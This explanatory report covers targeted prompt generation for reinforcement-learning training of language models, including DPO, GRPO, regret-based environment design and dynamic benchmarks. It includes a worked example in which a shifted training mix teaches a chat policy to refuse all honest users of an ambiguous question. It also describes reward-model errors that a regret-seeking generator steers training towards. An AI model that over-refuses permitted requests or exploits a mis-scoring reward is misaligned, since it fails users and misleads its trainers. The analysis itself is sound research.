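# Generating new prompts that target a language model's current weaknesses

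## What it means to write prompts for a model's weak points

Targeted prompt generation is a family of methods for training language models in which people or other models write new prompts aimed at what the model currently does badly. A prompt is the text a language model responds to, such as a question, an instruction or a problem to solve. Developers who train a model on preferences or rewards usually collect their prompts once, from users, contractors or public datasets, and train on that fixed collection until the model stops improving. At this stage the model learns only from its attempts at those prompts, so the training doesn't cover anything missing from the collection.

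In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained. The generator is whatever writes new prompts for it, and targeting means steering the generator with a measurement of the policy's current weaknesses. Generating new prompts usually gives the policy more prompts, more varied ones and often harder ones, and uses more computation, so it is hard to tell what caused any improvement. The natural control is untargeted generation, which uses the same writing procedure without the measurement. The main open question about targeted methods is how much of their gain remains when they are compared with this control.

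### How preference training works

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe, which starts with a model that has already learned from worked examples. This model, called the policy, receives a prompt and produces two responses, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A person marks the better response, and that mark is called a preference label. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such labels to give any response a single score. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, through the formula 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives 73%. The policy then answers prompts again, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement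 learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty (the KL term) keeps the policy near its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data.

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the answer can often replace the reward model. Where no such check exists, another language model, called a judge, may grade the responses.

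Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. For a prompt with a preferred response w and a rejected response l, it minimises

−log σ( β·log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β·log[π(l)/π_ref(l)] )

where π is the probability the policy gives a response, π_ref the probability under a frozen reference model, normally the starting model, β the strength of the tie to it, and σ the same S-shaped function as in Bradley–Terry. Each step makes w likelier and l less likely, with more force when the policy has the pair in the wrong order. Now suppose the two responses are equally good. The label is a coin toss, and over many labels the pushes cancel. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, turned this into a measurement: sample several responses to a prompt, compute for every pair the probability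 that one beats the other, and take the variance of those probabilities. They bounded the size of a prompt's DPO update by a multiple of the cube root of that variance. In a test with human labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a better model than training on all of them.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its use on a general assistant. The policy answers one prompt several times, say sixteen, and each response i receives a reward r_i. The response's advantage is (r_i − mean)/standard deviation, calculated over the sixteen rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all sixteen rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty, if there is one, remains in the update,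 as *ExTra* (2026) proves. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports the same effect in an experiment on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantage signal vanished and the penalty dominated the update.

Nearly equal rewards cause a different problem in GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small reward differences count as much as large ones, so if a reward model scores sixteen equally good answers between 0.70 and 0.71, the policy trains on the reward model's noise.

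A prompt on which all sixteen responses fail is as useless as one on which all sixteen succeed. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They showed that the size of the expected reward gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its rewards, however far the average reward is from the best possible. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many inputs had low rewards with almost no spread, and reinforcement learning barely raised those rewards. It helped to first train the model briefly to imitate worked answers. On some datasets, worked answers for 1% of the inputs were enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after imitation on all of them.

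So a useful weak point is something narrower than a prompt the policy gets wrong. It has to be a prompt the policy sometimes handles well and sometimes badly, a frontier prompt. The usual measure, where answers are right or wrong, is the solve rate, the share of sampled attempts that succeed. At a solve rate of 5%, about 44% of groups of sixteen contain no success at all; at 1%, about 85%. (Other methods estimate regret, the gap between the best achievable reward on a prompt and the reward the policy now expects there.)

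### Choosing prompts and writing them

The easiest way to waste fewer prompts is to pick better ones from the existing pool. In training runs for *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the share of prompts that the policy solved on every attempt kept rising, so each batch held fewer prompts that still produced an update. DAPO therefore uses dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts and discarding those with all-correct or all-wrong answers until the batch is full. Adding dynamic sampling raised the score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 42 to 50, but it was the last of several cumulative changes, and the size of the gain may depend on that order. The policy still has to generate sixteen responses to each prompt that is discarded. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids much of this work by predicting a prompt's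 difficulty before the policy attempts it.

Choosing prompts, however, cannot add any to the pool. Once every prompt in the pool is one the policy always solves or always fails, no selection rule will find a frontier prompt there. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, base their case for writing new prompts largely on this limit. The advantage of choosing is that every prompt comes from the original source. If users wrote the pool, even the hardest prompts chosen from it are things users asked, while there is no guarantee that a newly written prompt resembles anything users ask.

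### Query synthesis and its labelling problem

This trade-off arose decades before language models in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples a person should label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) separates methods that select real examples, either from a pool or one at a time from a stream, from query synthesis, in which the learner creates the examples itself. Early work favoured query synthesis. Freund, Seung and colleagues called it the constructive paradigm and placed most research on query learning in it.

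A toy problem in Dasgupta's *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* shows how well-chosen questions can reduce the number of labels a learner needs. Points on a line are labeled 0 to the left of an unknown threshold and 1 to the right. With 1,000 points, a learner that always asks about the middle of the remaining interval finds the threshold after about ten labels. This reduction is not general, since Dasgupta also constructs cases in which the learner needs every label. A learner that can generate its own points can search for the threshold without being given the 1,000 points.

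Baum and Lang tried query learning on neural networks in 1990, with a known target network supplying the labels. It worked well on a kind of problem where ordinary training had stalled at about 90% accuracy after 150 hours of computing. Two years later they replaced the target network with people and the task with handwritten characters, and the method failed. According to Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, the algorithm's typical query was something like a random-looking blur midway between a "5" and a "7", and people gave very inconsistent answers. According to Settles, many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrids with no natural meaning.

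Bad image synthesis was only part of the problem. An algorithm searching for the boundary between two categories will request labels for cases near it, where people disagree with each other and with themselves. Angluin and colleagues responded by letting the labeller answer "I don't know", in which case the learner may classify the item either way. A preference-labelling scheme that forces a choice between two responses doesn't record that the labeller was unsure.

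Dasgupta raises a further objection that holds even with perfect labels: synthetic queries are not drawn from the real data distribution, so what the learner gains may be of limited use on real cases. Both objections weaken when an experiment or a program supplies the answer. Settles' example is a laboratory robot that designed and ran its own yeast experiments, labelling each by whether a mutant grew. Its synthesised queries cut the cost of materials a hundredfold compared with random experiments and threefold compared with always running the cheapest one.

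Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, applied query synthesis to reward learning. Their method, ReQueST, generates hypothetical sequences of behaviour for a simulated agent, has a user label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a reward model on the labels. It searches for four kinds of sequence: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those the reward model scores highest (to catch undeserved high scores), those it scores lowest, and those unlike anything already labelled. The method therefore targets the reward model's weak points, whereas most later work on language models targets the policy's.

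In one task the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding a trap, and the training runs started so far from the trap that the agent rarely met it. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never fell in. Agents whose reward models had learned only from real behaviour failed 75% of the time. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of synthesising sequences from the effect of targeting them, but Reddy and colleagues also ran an untargeted control that drew random sequences from the same generative model. The control learned more slowly on digit recognition and the navigation task, and did clearly worse on a car-racing game. Targeting therefore helped beyond synthesis alone, at least in these small settings.

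ReQueST also lets researchers adjust how realistic the queries are. It maximises a query's usefulness plus λ times the log-probability of the query under a model of realistic behaviour. The queries can become incomprehensible when λ is zero and stop exploring when it is very high. The best setting varied by task. Navigation, which the researchers had built so that training and test differed sharply, needed unrealistic queries. Digit recognition did best with an intermediate setting, and car racing, where training and test were alike, did best with queries restricted to what was possible under the model. Simulated users supplied all the labels from the true reward function, so the experiments could not run into the trouble that Lang and Baum had with human labellers. This limitation matters a good deal for language models.

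### The training loop

Methods that write prompts for language models differ in detail, but most of them repeat some version of five steps.

1. Measure the policy. The developers take a set of existing prompts, the seed prompts, sample several responses to each, and record how the responses score.
2. Write new prompts. The generator works from the seeds, with the measurements deciding which seeds it uses or what it aims for.
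3. Filter. A rule decides which of the new prompts may enter training.
4. Label. The policy answers the prompts that are left, and people, a reward model, a judge or an automatic check scores the answers.
5. Train, with DPO, GRPO or a similar algorithm, and go back to measuring, since the weak points have now moved.

Suppose a policy answers two seed prompts eight times each. It answers "What is 15% of 80?" correctly all eight times, but "A jacket costs £40 after a 20% discount; what did it cost before?" only four times. A targeted generator would use the jacket question to write a harder one: "A shop cuts a coat's price by 20%, raises the new price by 25%, then takes £6 off at the till. The customer pays £54. What was the original price?" An untargeted generator that picks seeds at random would base about half its new prompts on "What is 15% of 80?"

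The generator also produces a version that omits the £54. That version has no answer, so the filter should drop it. The answer to the complete version is £60, because the cut and the rise cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). In eight attempts, the policy answers £60 twice, £57.14 four times, and something else twice. The £57.14 comes from adding −20% and +25% to get +5%. The solve rate is 25%, so the prompt passes.

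If a correct checker labels the responses, two receive a reward of 1 and six a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so GRPO gives each correct response an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The policy shifts towards the reasoning that produced £60. Some rounds later, it solves the coat problem in all eight attempts. The advantages are then all zero, so the problem no longer provides a learning signal and the generator has to produce a different one.

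But if nobody has worked out the answer and the labelling step uses the most common response instead, £57.14 counts as correct. The four responses with the arithmetic mistake get an advantage of +1 and the two right ones get −1, so training makes the policy worse at the thing it was weak at while the measured solve rate rises.

There are three main ways to write these prompts. People can write them by hand, trying one after another until the target model fails. A language model can be instructed to rewrite existing prompts. Ye and colleagues' method, eva, does this, favouring prompts where the target model's best sampled response scores well above its others. Researchers can also train a second model to pose problems, rewarding it when the problems are hard but not impossible for the target model.

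Three things can go wrong with any of them. A prompt can be unanswerable, like the coat problem without the £54, and still appear difficult by every measurement of the policy. Labels can be unreliable, and they tend to be worst on the hard and unusual prompts that targeting is meant to produce. Over many rounds, the prompts can also drift away from those the policy is meant to do well on, for example towards problems about coats with seven successive discounts, which customers never ask about.

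## Theory: why a generator should seek regret and not failure

A generator that is rewarded whenever the policy fails can succeed by writing prompts that nobody could answer. Researchers encountered this problem with simulated mazes and robots before text, and much of the theory behind targeted prompts comes from that work.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gave the field of unsupervised environment design its name. In this setup, a developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as a grid where the walls, the start and the goal can go anywhere. Each way of filling in those features is a level, which for a language model is a prompt. A generator (these papers call it the teacher) builds levels, a policy (the student) trains on them, and the generator then builds more to suit the policy's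 new abilities.

Dennis and colleagues compared three ways to choose levels. Domain randomisation draws them at random, regardless of the policy's ability. Minimax training chooses the level where the policy earns the least, and their proposal chooses the level where the policy has the most regret. All three have counterparts in the older theory of decisions under ignorance, where Wald proposed maximising the worst payoff and Savage proposed minimising the worst regret.

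### Regret and what the equilibrium guarantees

Let U(π, x) be the expected reward of policy π on prompt x. Regret is the distance from the best that any policy could do there:

Regret(π, x) = max over π′ of U(π′, x) − U(π, x)

Take three prompts with these rewards:

| Prompt | Best achievable reward | Current reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Frontier | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
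| Impossible | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

A generator that minimises reward picks the impossible prompt. Training on it changes nothing, so the generator picks it again in every later round. A generator that maximises regret picks the frontier prompt. Once training raises the reward on that prompt to 0.89, its regret falls to 0.01 and the generator moves on to a different prompt.

The minimax regret objective turns this into a game. The generator chooses x to maximise regret, and the policy chooses its behaviour to minimise that maximum: min over π of max over x of Regret(π, x). The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues proved that at equilibrium, no other policy has a lower worst-case regret over all levels.

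A second theorem gives conditions under which the policy with the lowest worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible. First, every reward must count clearly as a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread within either class. Second, there must be a single policy that succeeds on every level where success is possible. Rewards of 0.8 to 1.0 for success and 0 to 0.1 for failure meet the first condition, since the gap is 0.7 and the spreads are 0.2 and 0.1. A judge's grade on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 doesn't meet it, so the policy with the lowest worst-case regret may fall somewhat short everywhere.

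The guarantee also depends on training reaching the equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unlikely when both players are neural networks, because training in such games isn't guaranteed to converge. They offer a version that provably converges to a point where neither player can gain by a small change. Its generator only adjusts how often each level in a finite list appears. The method beat earlier ones in two of three test environments, although the researchers relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions in those runs because they hurt performance. Because the generator only chooses from existing levels, the proof doesn't cover generators that write new prompts, which are the main subject of this report.

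### Estimating an optimum nobody knows

Nobody knows the best achievable reward on a newly written prompt, so every practical method estimates regret. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels as the policy. Their algorithm, PAIRED, subtracts the policy's average reward on a level from the antagonist's best, and rewards both the generator and the antagonist with the difference. If a maze is impossible, both agents fail and the generator gets no reward. If the agents' reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the generator gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the antagonist solves and the policy doesn't, so difficulty should rise in small steps.

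Policies trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials on a hand-designed labyrinth that no agent had seen in training, compared with 10% for policies trained with minimax and 0% for those trained on random levels. On a harder maze, the rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

PAIRED's regret estimate is biased because it compares the antagonist's best result with the policy's average. Suppose both agents solve a level half the time. The best of several antagonist attempts will almost certainly be a success, while the policy's average will be about 0.5, so the estimated regret is close to 0.5 even though neither agent is better. Ye and colleagues' eva makes a similar comparison among one model's responses. The antagonist also requires extra compute. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, on a fixed budget, a more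 accurate estimate for each task means evaluating fewer tasks.

Prioritised level replay does not use an antagonist. It generates random levels, scores them, and trains mostly on those with the highest scores. Its two usual scores use the policy's value function V, a learned prediction of the reward still to come. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which outcomes exceed V's predictions, counting shortfalls as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest reward ever obtained on the level and subtracts V.

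In the simplest case, the policy answers a single prompt and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the solve rate, and suppose V equals p exactly. A correct answer has probability p and a reward 1 − p above the prediction, so positive value loss averages p(1 − p). Maximum Monte Carlo gives −p before the first success and 1 − p after it. If the policy always solves a prompt but V wrongly predicts 0.6, both scores are 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 that positive value loss gives to a prompt solved half the time with an accurate V. A poor value function can thus send the generator back to prompts the policy has already mastered.

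Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in practice in *No Regrets*. They took 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from never solved to always solved, and compared each level's scores with its success rate, p. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with p(1 − p) and correlated slightly with p. Positive value loss correlated weakly with p(1 − p), but was so noisy that it also favoured solved levels. During training, the policy already solved about 85% of attempts at the levels that prioritised replay had stored. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor value estimates, since the robot sees little of its surroundings.

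They proposed using p(1 − p) directly and called it learnability. One can read it as the chance of a success to learn from, p, times the room left for improvement, 1 − p. It is also the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1, and Razin and colleagues' theorem shows that this kind of spread limits the gradient. Their method, Sampling for Learnability, tries the policy on thousands of random levels and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p). The levels it chose had an average success rate of 59% and a learnability of 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25, while levels stored by prioritised replay had a learnability of 0.01 to 0.02.

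In the single-robot task, all the methods had similar average success rates over 10,000 random solvable levels, including domain randomisation, the untargeted control. But Sampling for Learnability was clearly ahead on each policy's worst levels. Reporting only the average over ordinary cases may therefore hide the effect of targeting.

Rutherford and colleagues also tested regret itself. On a solvable level with a 0-or-1 reward, regret is 1 − p, so they ranked levels by 1 − p and included only solvable ones. This worked about as well as ranking by learnability. Without the restriction it did badly, because unsolvable levels have p = 0, so they got the highest score and filled the training set. Ranking by regret therefore worked in this test, but it needed a separate way to identify solvable levels.

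Learnability and true regret still disagree about some prompts, as this table of right-or-wrong cases shows:

| Prompt | Best solve rate | Current solve rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Half solved | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Solvable, never solved yet | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Impossible | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
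| Graded by a coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Regret is at its maximum on the prompt that is solvable but never solved, yet GRPO gets no signal from it. Selecting by learnability skips this prompt, which saves computation now but gives the generator no incentive to write an easier version that leads towards it. Learnability makes the opposite error on the coin-toss prompt, where rewards vary a lot but the policy can't learn anything from them. Rutherford and colleagues exclude this case by limiting learnability to deterministic tasks with two outcomes, but scores from language-model judges don't meet those conditions.

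Later work tried to fix one or the other of these measures. Monette and colleagues, still working in deterministic environments, extended learnability to graded rewards by using the variance of the returns. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* objects that learnability is zero on feasible tasks the policy has not yet solved, and trains a classifier to predict which tasks are feasible.

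Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, returned to estimating regret. They observe that a policy usually does worse than it expected on a hard level, while positive value loss rewards levels where it does better. Their score instead measures how far V, the policy's estimate of its return, drops during an attempt. If V is accurate and the environment is deterministic, an optimal policy could achieve at least the highest return V predicted during the attempt, so the drop is a lower bound on regret. If V is too optimistic, impossible levels can score highly. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the policy has never solved, so, like learnability, it misses levels that are solvable but not yet solved. The score outperforms the older estimates in their experiments and needs far fewer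 attempts per level than measuring a success rate.

### Editing the levels that scored well

Training the generator by reinforcement learning is hard because the generator makes many choices to build one level and receives a single score at the end. Random generation avoids that difficulty but rarely produces a good level when many levels are possible. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which instead edits levels that have already scored well.

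ACCEL keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret. It trains the policy on one of them, makes a few random changes to the level (in a maze, it adds or removes some blocks or moves the goal), and tests the policy on the result without training on it. If the edited level's estimated regret is high enough, the level enters the store and may be edited again. Starting from empty rooms, this process produced mazes with more walls and longer solutions than other methods did. Policies trained with ACCEL solved nearly all the test mazes, while those trained with prioritised replay, the next best method, solved less than 80%.

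ACCEL assumes that regret changes smoothly, so a level a few edits away from a good one is probably good too. This is often true of edits to the blocks in a maze, but often not of edits to the sentences in a prompt. For example, removing "The customer pays £54" from the coat problem changes it from a frontier prompt to an impossible one. ACCEL also depends on its regret estimate. In Rutherford and colleagues' navigation task, the policy already solved 94% to 97% of attempts at the levels ACCEL had stored. ACCEL's success in mazes is therefore weak evidence that high estimated regret identifies frontier problems elsewhere.

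*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) replaces random edits with a language model that rewrites the code of a survival game. It ranks levels by learnability, following Rutherford and colleagues. The language model may rewrite a level only if the policy solves that level at least half the time and fails more than three-quarters of its attempts at every variant written so far. New variants are therefore written where the earlier ones were too large a step up in difficulty. The trained agent sometimes won late-game fights that agents trained by earlier methods never won, and its average score was 17% above the best baseline.

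### When a changed mixture teaches the wrong decision

A generator also changes how often each kind of situation occurs in training. This can teach the learner to make bad decisions even if every level is solvable and every reward is correct. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift.

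In one task, an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is right on each level, and the agent can't tell which. The reward is 3 for an apple when apples are right and 10 for a banana when bananas are right. Apples are right on 70% of levels, so always eating the apple earns an average reward of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. The banana is the better choice until apples are right on more than 10/13 of levels, or about 77%. If the generator selects levels so that apples are right on 85% of them, the apple earns 2.55 and the banana 1.5, so the policy learns to eat apples, which is correct for those levels. On the original levels, that policy earns 2.1, while always eating the banana would earn 3.0.

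In the experiment, a regret-based method kept changing which fruit was usually right, because that kept regret high. The agent it trained did worse than one trained on random levels. The fix let the method choose the rooms but drew the fruit at the true 70% rate. The agent then benefited from gradually increasing difficulty and still learned the right choice.

The shift does no harm when the policy can observe the relevant fact. A generator can show the agent any number of eight-room levels, because the agent can tell how many rooms it has crossed. The harm comes from facts that affect the best decision but stay hidden from the policy.

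The direction of the shift can also be hard to guess. Jiang and colleagues tested a racing car on tracks with invisible black ice. The regret-based method showed the car less ice than random selection did, though one might expect it to show too much and make the car timid. The reason is probably that rewards, and therefore regrets, are higher on clear tracks. At realistic ice rates, the car trained with this method scored 543, compared with 581 for random tracks and about 617 for the two methods that corrected for the shift. One of those, SAMPLR, lets the generator choose icy tracks but computes each training step as if the ice had been redrawn at its true rate, given what the car has experienced so far. On tracks with ice on 40% of the surface, SAMPLR scored 195, compared with 95 for random training. SAMPLR requires knowledge of the true rates and a simulator that can return to any state.

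For a chat assistant, the hidden fact is often what the user wants. Suppose 2% of the people who send a certain ambiguous question mean harm. A helpful answer is worth +1 if the asker is honest and −9 if malicious, and a refusal is worth 0. Answering is then worth 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80 on average, and refusing is better only if more than 10% of askers are malicious. A generator that seeks failures might raise the malicious share to 20% in training. Answering would then average −1.0, so the policy would learn to refuse everyone who sends the question, including the 98% of real users who mean no harm.

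Mixing in real prompts helps only if there are enough of them. Mitsides and colleagues keep 20% of training on the original game to limit distribution shift. The same proportion here would reduce the malicious share from 20% to 16.4%, and refusing would still be the better choice.

### What changes when the levels are prompts

In a maze, a program can check whether the agent reached the goal. On open-ended prompts, the reward comes from a reward model or a judge, which is sometimes wrong, so the estimated regret can be wrong too. Suppose the policy gives a short correct answer and the reward model scores it 0.60, while a long, confident and wrong answer would score 0.95. The estimated regret is 0.35, and training on the prompt makes the policy worse. A generator that maximises regret will tend to find such prompts, because an overrated bad answer raises the estimate just as a better answer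 would. Reddy and colleagues also searched for overrated behaviour, but they had a user label it to improve the reward model. A fixed reward model would keep overrating the same answers.

Some regret also can't be removed by training. Suppose a generator writes the prompt "Summarise this article briefly" with a hidden grading rule that accepts only a one-sentence summary half the time and only a one-paragraph summary the other half. Each rule has a response that earns 1, but the policy can't see which rule applies, so it can average at most 0.5 and its regret never falls below 0.5. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe the consequence as regret stagnation, in which the generator keeps returning to levels where the policy already does as well as it can and neglects levels with a smaller regret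 that training could remove. They add a second score for how unfamiliar the policy's experience on a level is, which also makes near-copies of one high-regret level less likely to be chosen.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) gives a more formal answer. Once the game reaches equilibrium, the method solves it again over the levels the generator has not yet used, and repeats this until none are left. Each round keeps the regret already achieved on the earlier levels and never worsens the worst case among the remaining ones. Covering every level this way is feasible for a small grid but not for text.

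Mazes also differ from prompts because a developer can define every possible level by fixing the size of the grid and the number of blocks, which gives "the worst regret over all levels" a clear meaning. Prompts have no such boundary. The worst case over all strings would include riddles in invented languages and questions that no user will ever send, and a policy that performed well on those might be no better for the people who use it. So the developer has to set the boundary with seed prompts, source documents or a filter, and the guarantee doesn't cover prompts outside it.

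### SPADE: regret scores in a language-model system

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) deals with several of these problems at once. It uses one language model as both generator and policy. As generator, the model reads a document sampled from a large text collection and writes a small interactive environment in Python, such as a deduction game or a set of simulated office tools, with code that checks success. It also writes a hint, which may explain the main idea but must not reveal the answer. As policy, the model plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The regret estimate is the difference between the two average rewards.

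The hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist and can detect the case that learnability misses. In one published example, the policy failed every time without the hint and succeeded every time with it. The example's learnability would be zero, but its estimated regret is 1. The hint should make no difference on an impossible environment.

But a hint can also reveal something the policy could never have worked out. If the task is to guess a random number in one try and the hint narrows it to two, the estimated regret is large and will stay large however skilled the policy becomes. The equilibrium theorem in *SPADE* rules this out by assuming that the hint always raises the policy to the best result achievable without a hint, and that the policy can learn to behave the same way unaided. Under these assumptions, the policy at equilibrium is optimal on every valid environment. The experiments didn't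 always fit them. For long stretches with the two smaller models (4 and 8 billion parameters), the average regret estimate was negative, so either the hints were misleading the policy or the measurement was mostly noise.

SPADE stores past environments with their regret scores and gives the generator high-scoring ones to vary, much as ACCEL does. But regret, with negative values set to zero, has a weight of only 0.4 in the generator's reward. The other 0.6 goes to a difficulty term that is highest when the policy wins between 40% and 60% of its games. The two smaller models improved by more than five points on average, but the difficulty term may have had much of the influence on which environments the generator produced for them.

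With the largest model, of 30 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues compared several versions on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code and reasoning:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |
| Reward based on departure from recent average success, in place of regret and the difficulty term | 55.9 |
| No source documents | 53.5 |
| No stored environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed set written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
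| Fixed set written in advance by the untrained model | 51.4 |
| No training at all | 50.2 |
| Generator neither trained nor given stored environments | 40.5 |

The last version is closest to an untargeted control, since the same model keeps writing environments from documents without any measurement of the policy. It finished almost ten points below the untrained model. A fixed set of environments written by the same untrained model caused no such drop, so something probably went wrong in that run beyond the loss of targeting. The 18-point gap to full SPADE is therefore a poor measure of what targeting adds. Comparison with the fixed sets suggests a gain of five to seven points, though they differ from SPADE in other ways.

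The contribution of regret itself is harder to determine from these numbers. The 2.4-point advantage over the alternative reward is for the whole mixture, and there is no version with the difficulty term alone. Removing the stored environments lowered performance by 5.1 points, but that removed the examples along with their scores. A version that kept the examples and drew them at random would show whether the regret scores mattered.

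The documents kept the environments varied. Without them, the generator at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row, and a measure of variety fell from 0.68 to 0.04. Regret could not prevent this because it is calculated for each environment separately, regardless of whether the generator has written the same one before.

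## Theory: why repeated rounds can stop helping

The theory of regret concerns which prompt to train on next, but it doesn't settle whether another round of finding weak points and retraining will help. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied that question for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. A dynamic benchmark is a dataset that grows as people add examples the current model gets wrong.

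Each round in their model has two steps. Developers fit a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the current data. Annotators then find every input in the real distribution that the classifier gets wrong, and these inputs form a new batch. The next training set mixes the original data with every batch so far, in equal shares. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each input. Shirali and colleagues assume that a perfect classifier exists, that annotators miss nothing and that data are unlimited. Real projects have none of these advantages, which makes the negative results more worrying.

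If fitting were perfect (ε = 0), no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake, so at most one of three classifiers would be wrong on any input and their majority vote would always be right. When ε is above zero and the original data match the real distribution, three rounds reduce the vote's error to at most 11ε², so an error of 1% falls to 0.11% or less.

This guarantee applies to the vote, not to any single classifier. By the third round, the original data make up a third of the training set, so the third classifier can misclassify 3% of that data and still meet its overall error limit of 1%. Language-model developers normally keep only the latest policy, so they can't rely on the guarantee.

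### A mistake that survives every round

Shirali and colleagues also proved that the vote's error may never fall below ε²/8, however many rounds follow. Their construction is easy to follow with ε = 10% and 800 equally common questions. Every classifier gets 20 questions wrong:

| Classifier | Questions it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| First | 1 to 20 |
| Second | 1, and 21 to 39 |
| Third | 1, and 40 to 58 |

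Each later classifier follows the same pattern, missing 2.5% of the original questions (20 of 800) and 5% of each earlier batch of errors (question 1 out of 20). Its error on any mixture of these is at most 5%, well within the 10% limit. The vote corrects every mistake that only one classifier makes, but every classifier misses question 1, so the vote's error stays at 1/800, which is ε²/8. After 20 rounds, the construction reuses old classifiers. By then each batch makes up less than 5% of the mixture, so a reused classifier can miss its own batch entirely and still have an error under 10%.

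The annotators report question 1 in every round, but the classifier can keep getting it wrong, because the question never makes up more than about 5% of the training data and the classifier may get 10% of that data wrong. Boosting, an older technique that keeps increasing the weight of repeated errors, would in theory drive the error to zero. Shirali and colleagues consider it impractical here because it requires reweighting every possible input.

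The theorem shows that a bad sequence like this can happen, not that it usually does. The upper and lower bounds also differ by a factor of 88, so they allow some progress after the third round.

To see how often progress stalls in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and 50 times on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so zero error was possible. On both datasets, the vote's error levelled off above zero. Runs whose early classifiers shared mistakes in the way the proof describes tended to finish with more errors (correlations of 0.46 and 0.68). The vote's error at the same early stage did not significantly predict its final error.

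These simulations support the proposed mechanism, but they only reweighted existing examples, and the networks had 40,000 and 120,000 parameters. So the simulations can't show when a large language model would stall on newly written prompts.

### Noisy labels and a costlier design

Random labels can make up much of the training data as early as the second round. Suppose that 5% of inputs have random labels, perhaps because annotators disagree about them, and that the classifier's error is at most 1% above the unavoidable minimum. No classifier can do better than chance on the random labels, so they cause errors on 2.5% of all inputs, and the other inputs add at most 1%. At least 71% of the first batch of errors is therefore noise, and after mixing with the original data, noise makes up at least 38% of the next training set. Shirali and colleagues prove that noise remains a substantial share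 of the training data for a number of rounds proportional to the noise rate divided by ε.

Automatic checks of mathematics or code largely avoid this problem, but preference labels and judges don't. Random preference labels mostly cancel out in DPO, so they mainly waste labelling effort. But if a judge errs consistently in one direction, repeated targeting will concentrate training on its errors.

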